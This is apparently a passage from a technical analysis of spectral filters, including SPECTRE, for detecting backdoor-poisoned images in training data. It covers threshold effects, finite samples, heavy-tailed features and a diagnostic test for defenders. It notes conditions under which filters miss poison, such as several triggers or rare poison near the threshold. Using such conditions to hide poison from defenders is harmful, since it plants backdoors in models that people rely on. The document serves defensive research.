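Hayase and colleagues found that the plain filter removed 471 of 500 poisoned images when all had the same trigger, 172 when they were split between two triggers, and 147 when they were split among three. After they rescaled the representations by the clean covariance, the poisoned images in the two-trigger case appeared as separate clusters along the leading directions. Poisoned images can also form several groups without the attacker intending it, for example if they come from several source classes that remain distinct in the network's representations.

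### Finite samples near the threshold

The limit formula has a sharp corner at ℓ = √γ. In a finite class, the transition is spread over a range of spike strengths. Bloemendal and colleagues explain its width by comparing two quantities:

1. With K the smaller of p and n, the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates by an amount of order K^(−2/3).
2. The limit of the poison's eigenvalue exceeds the upper end of the noise interval by (ℓ − √γ)²/ℓ, which grows only as the square of the distance from the threshold.
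3. The poison's eigenvalue therefore stands clear of the noise only when ℓ exceeds √γ by a relative amount larger than about K^(−1/3).

For 5,000 points and 5,000 features, K^(−1/3) is about 6%. Halving it would take eight times as many of each.

Close to the threshold, the error of the overlap formula is at most of order 1/√(p(ℓ/√γ − 1)), apart from factors that grow very slowly with p. The values for p = n = 4,000 are as follows.

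| ℓ | Limit of β² | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

At 5% above the threshold, the possible error is larger than the prediction. *Eigenvector distribution in the critical regime of BBP transition* (Bao and Wang, 2020) studies a related model, complex Gaussian matrices with an added spike. It shows that at the threshold itself, the squared overlap remains random however large the matrix, with a typical size of order N^(−1/3) for an N-by-N matrix. Bao and Wang expect a similar result for complex sample covariance matrices, but their method does not work for real ones.

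These errors matter most for rare poison. At ε = 0.5% and p = n, recall reaches 95% when the spike is only 11% above the threshold, while at ε = 5% the spike must be 79% above it. So nearly all of the rise in recall for the rarer poison happens near the threshold, where the overlap is least predictable. A small error in the overlap also affects recall more when poison is rare, because the large distance ‖Δ‖ multiplies the error. At ℓ = 1.05, recall would be about 24% with an overlap of 0.02 and 94% with an overlap of 0.10. The limit formula predicts 62%, which is a poor guide to any single data set.

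Below the threshold, a spectral filter does slightly better on finite samples than predicted. Bloemendal and colleagues find that the top eigenvectors retain some bias toward a spike even when it is too weak to produce a separate eigenvalue. With p = n = 4,000 and a spike 20% below the threshold, the average overlap is about 0.011, or 45 times that of a random direction. At ε = 5%, this overlap raises recall from 7.5% to only about 10%.

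The fluctuations are easier to describe further above the threshold. *Statistical inference for principal components of spiked covariance matrices* (Bao, Ding and colleagues, 2020) derives the distribution of the top eigenvectors' components along any fixed direction, once the spike exceeds the threshold by clearly more than n^(−1/3). The result also requires spikes of different strengths to be far enough apart that their sample eigenvalues stay separate. It could be used to put error bars on a predicted overlap.

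### Heavy-tailed features

The recall formula assumes that few clean points lie far from their mean. If clean scores have heavy tails, extreme clean points use up the removal budget before the filter reaches the poison.

Heavy-tailed scores can lower recall when poison is rare. If both groups' scores follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1, and the gap stays at d = 4.59 and the budget at 1.5, recall with 5% poison is about 98%, as for Gaussian scores. With 0.5% poison, recall falls from 94% for Gaussian scores to 59%. The filter deletes more points at 5% poison, so its cut-off falls where the t and Gaussian distributions have similar tails. At 0.5%, the cut-off is far enough out for the heavy tail to matter.

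Heavy tails can also change the top eigenvector. A single clean point unusually far from the mean in all its features adds variance along its own direction. Suppose p = n and the point's squared distance from the mean is R times the typical value. If R exceeds 2, the point creates an eigenvalue outside the noise interval, where a spike of strength R − 1 would put it. An image at twice the typical distance has R = 4, so its eigenvalue matches that of poison of strength 3. If the image's eigenvalue is the largest, the top eigenvector points toward that image, and the filter deletes it but ranks the rest almost at random.

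The proofs behind the overlap formula exclude such points. Bloemendal and colleagues assume that a large number of the noise's moments are bounded. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder case in which data points have unequal but bounded weights. If very large weights are rare enough and there are enough features per point, the overlap jumps at the threshold. In finite samples, the overlap can then be substantial below the threshold and vary widely between samples. Unequal weights can therefore make the limiting threshold too pessimistic, but the result does not cover unbounded tails.

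The evidence from backdoor experiments is indirect. Hayase and colleagues blame heavy-tailed clean directions for SPECTRE's failures when it keeps too many dimensions. In one attack it worked with up to 55 directions and failed with 60. A fixed choice of 100 directions removed 87% of the poison on average over their attacks, but only 4% in the worst case. Choosing the number separately for each data set raised these figures to 98% and 87%. Hayase and colleagues don't report measurements of the tails, and the robust covariance estimate could have failed for other reasons, such as too few points for so many dimensions.

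### The formula as a benchmark

The formula may still be useful as a benchmark, because a departure from it helps to identify which assumption failed. The one-pixel attacks on the deer class support this view. With the fitted distance of 4.75, the two-group model roughly matches the filter's removal counts. In the model, the filter fails at 125 images because the spike has only about 60% of the strength needed to reach the BBP threshold.

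The threshold was probably not the main obstacle, even though the formula matched the counts. If it had been, SPECTRE should have failed too. At this strength, the result of Bloemendal and colleagues implies that each leading eigenvector would contain about 0.24% of the squared length of Δ̂, so a hundred of them would contain at most about a quarter. Within that subspace, the groups would be roughly 2.3 standard deviations apart, too close for high recall, yet SPECTRE removed 122 of the 125 images. A strong natural direction also explains the plain filter's below-chance count better than sampling noise does.

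This diagnosis requires knowing which images were poisoned. A defender who doesn't know this can still test part of the model by splitting the class at random and computing the top eigenvector of each half. In the two-group model, the cosine between the two eigenvectors should be close to the overlap β² at an aspect ratio of 2γ. With p = n, a top eigenvalue of 5.33 implies ℓ = 3 and a cosine of 0.47. A single extreme image can produce the same eigenvalue, but it belongs to only one half, so the cosine would be near zero. Two groups of similar strength could also lower the cosine, but the planes spanned by each half's top two eigenvectors would still partly align.

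The test cannot identify poison, because a natural direction of the same strength gives the same eigenvalue and cosine. A poisoned group with a wide spread can also produce a stable eigenvector that points away from Δ. To tell these cases apart, the defender has to inspect some of the highest-scoring images or compare the class with data known to be clean.
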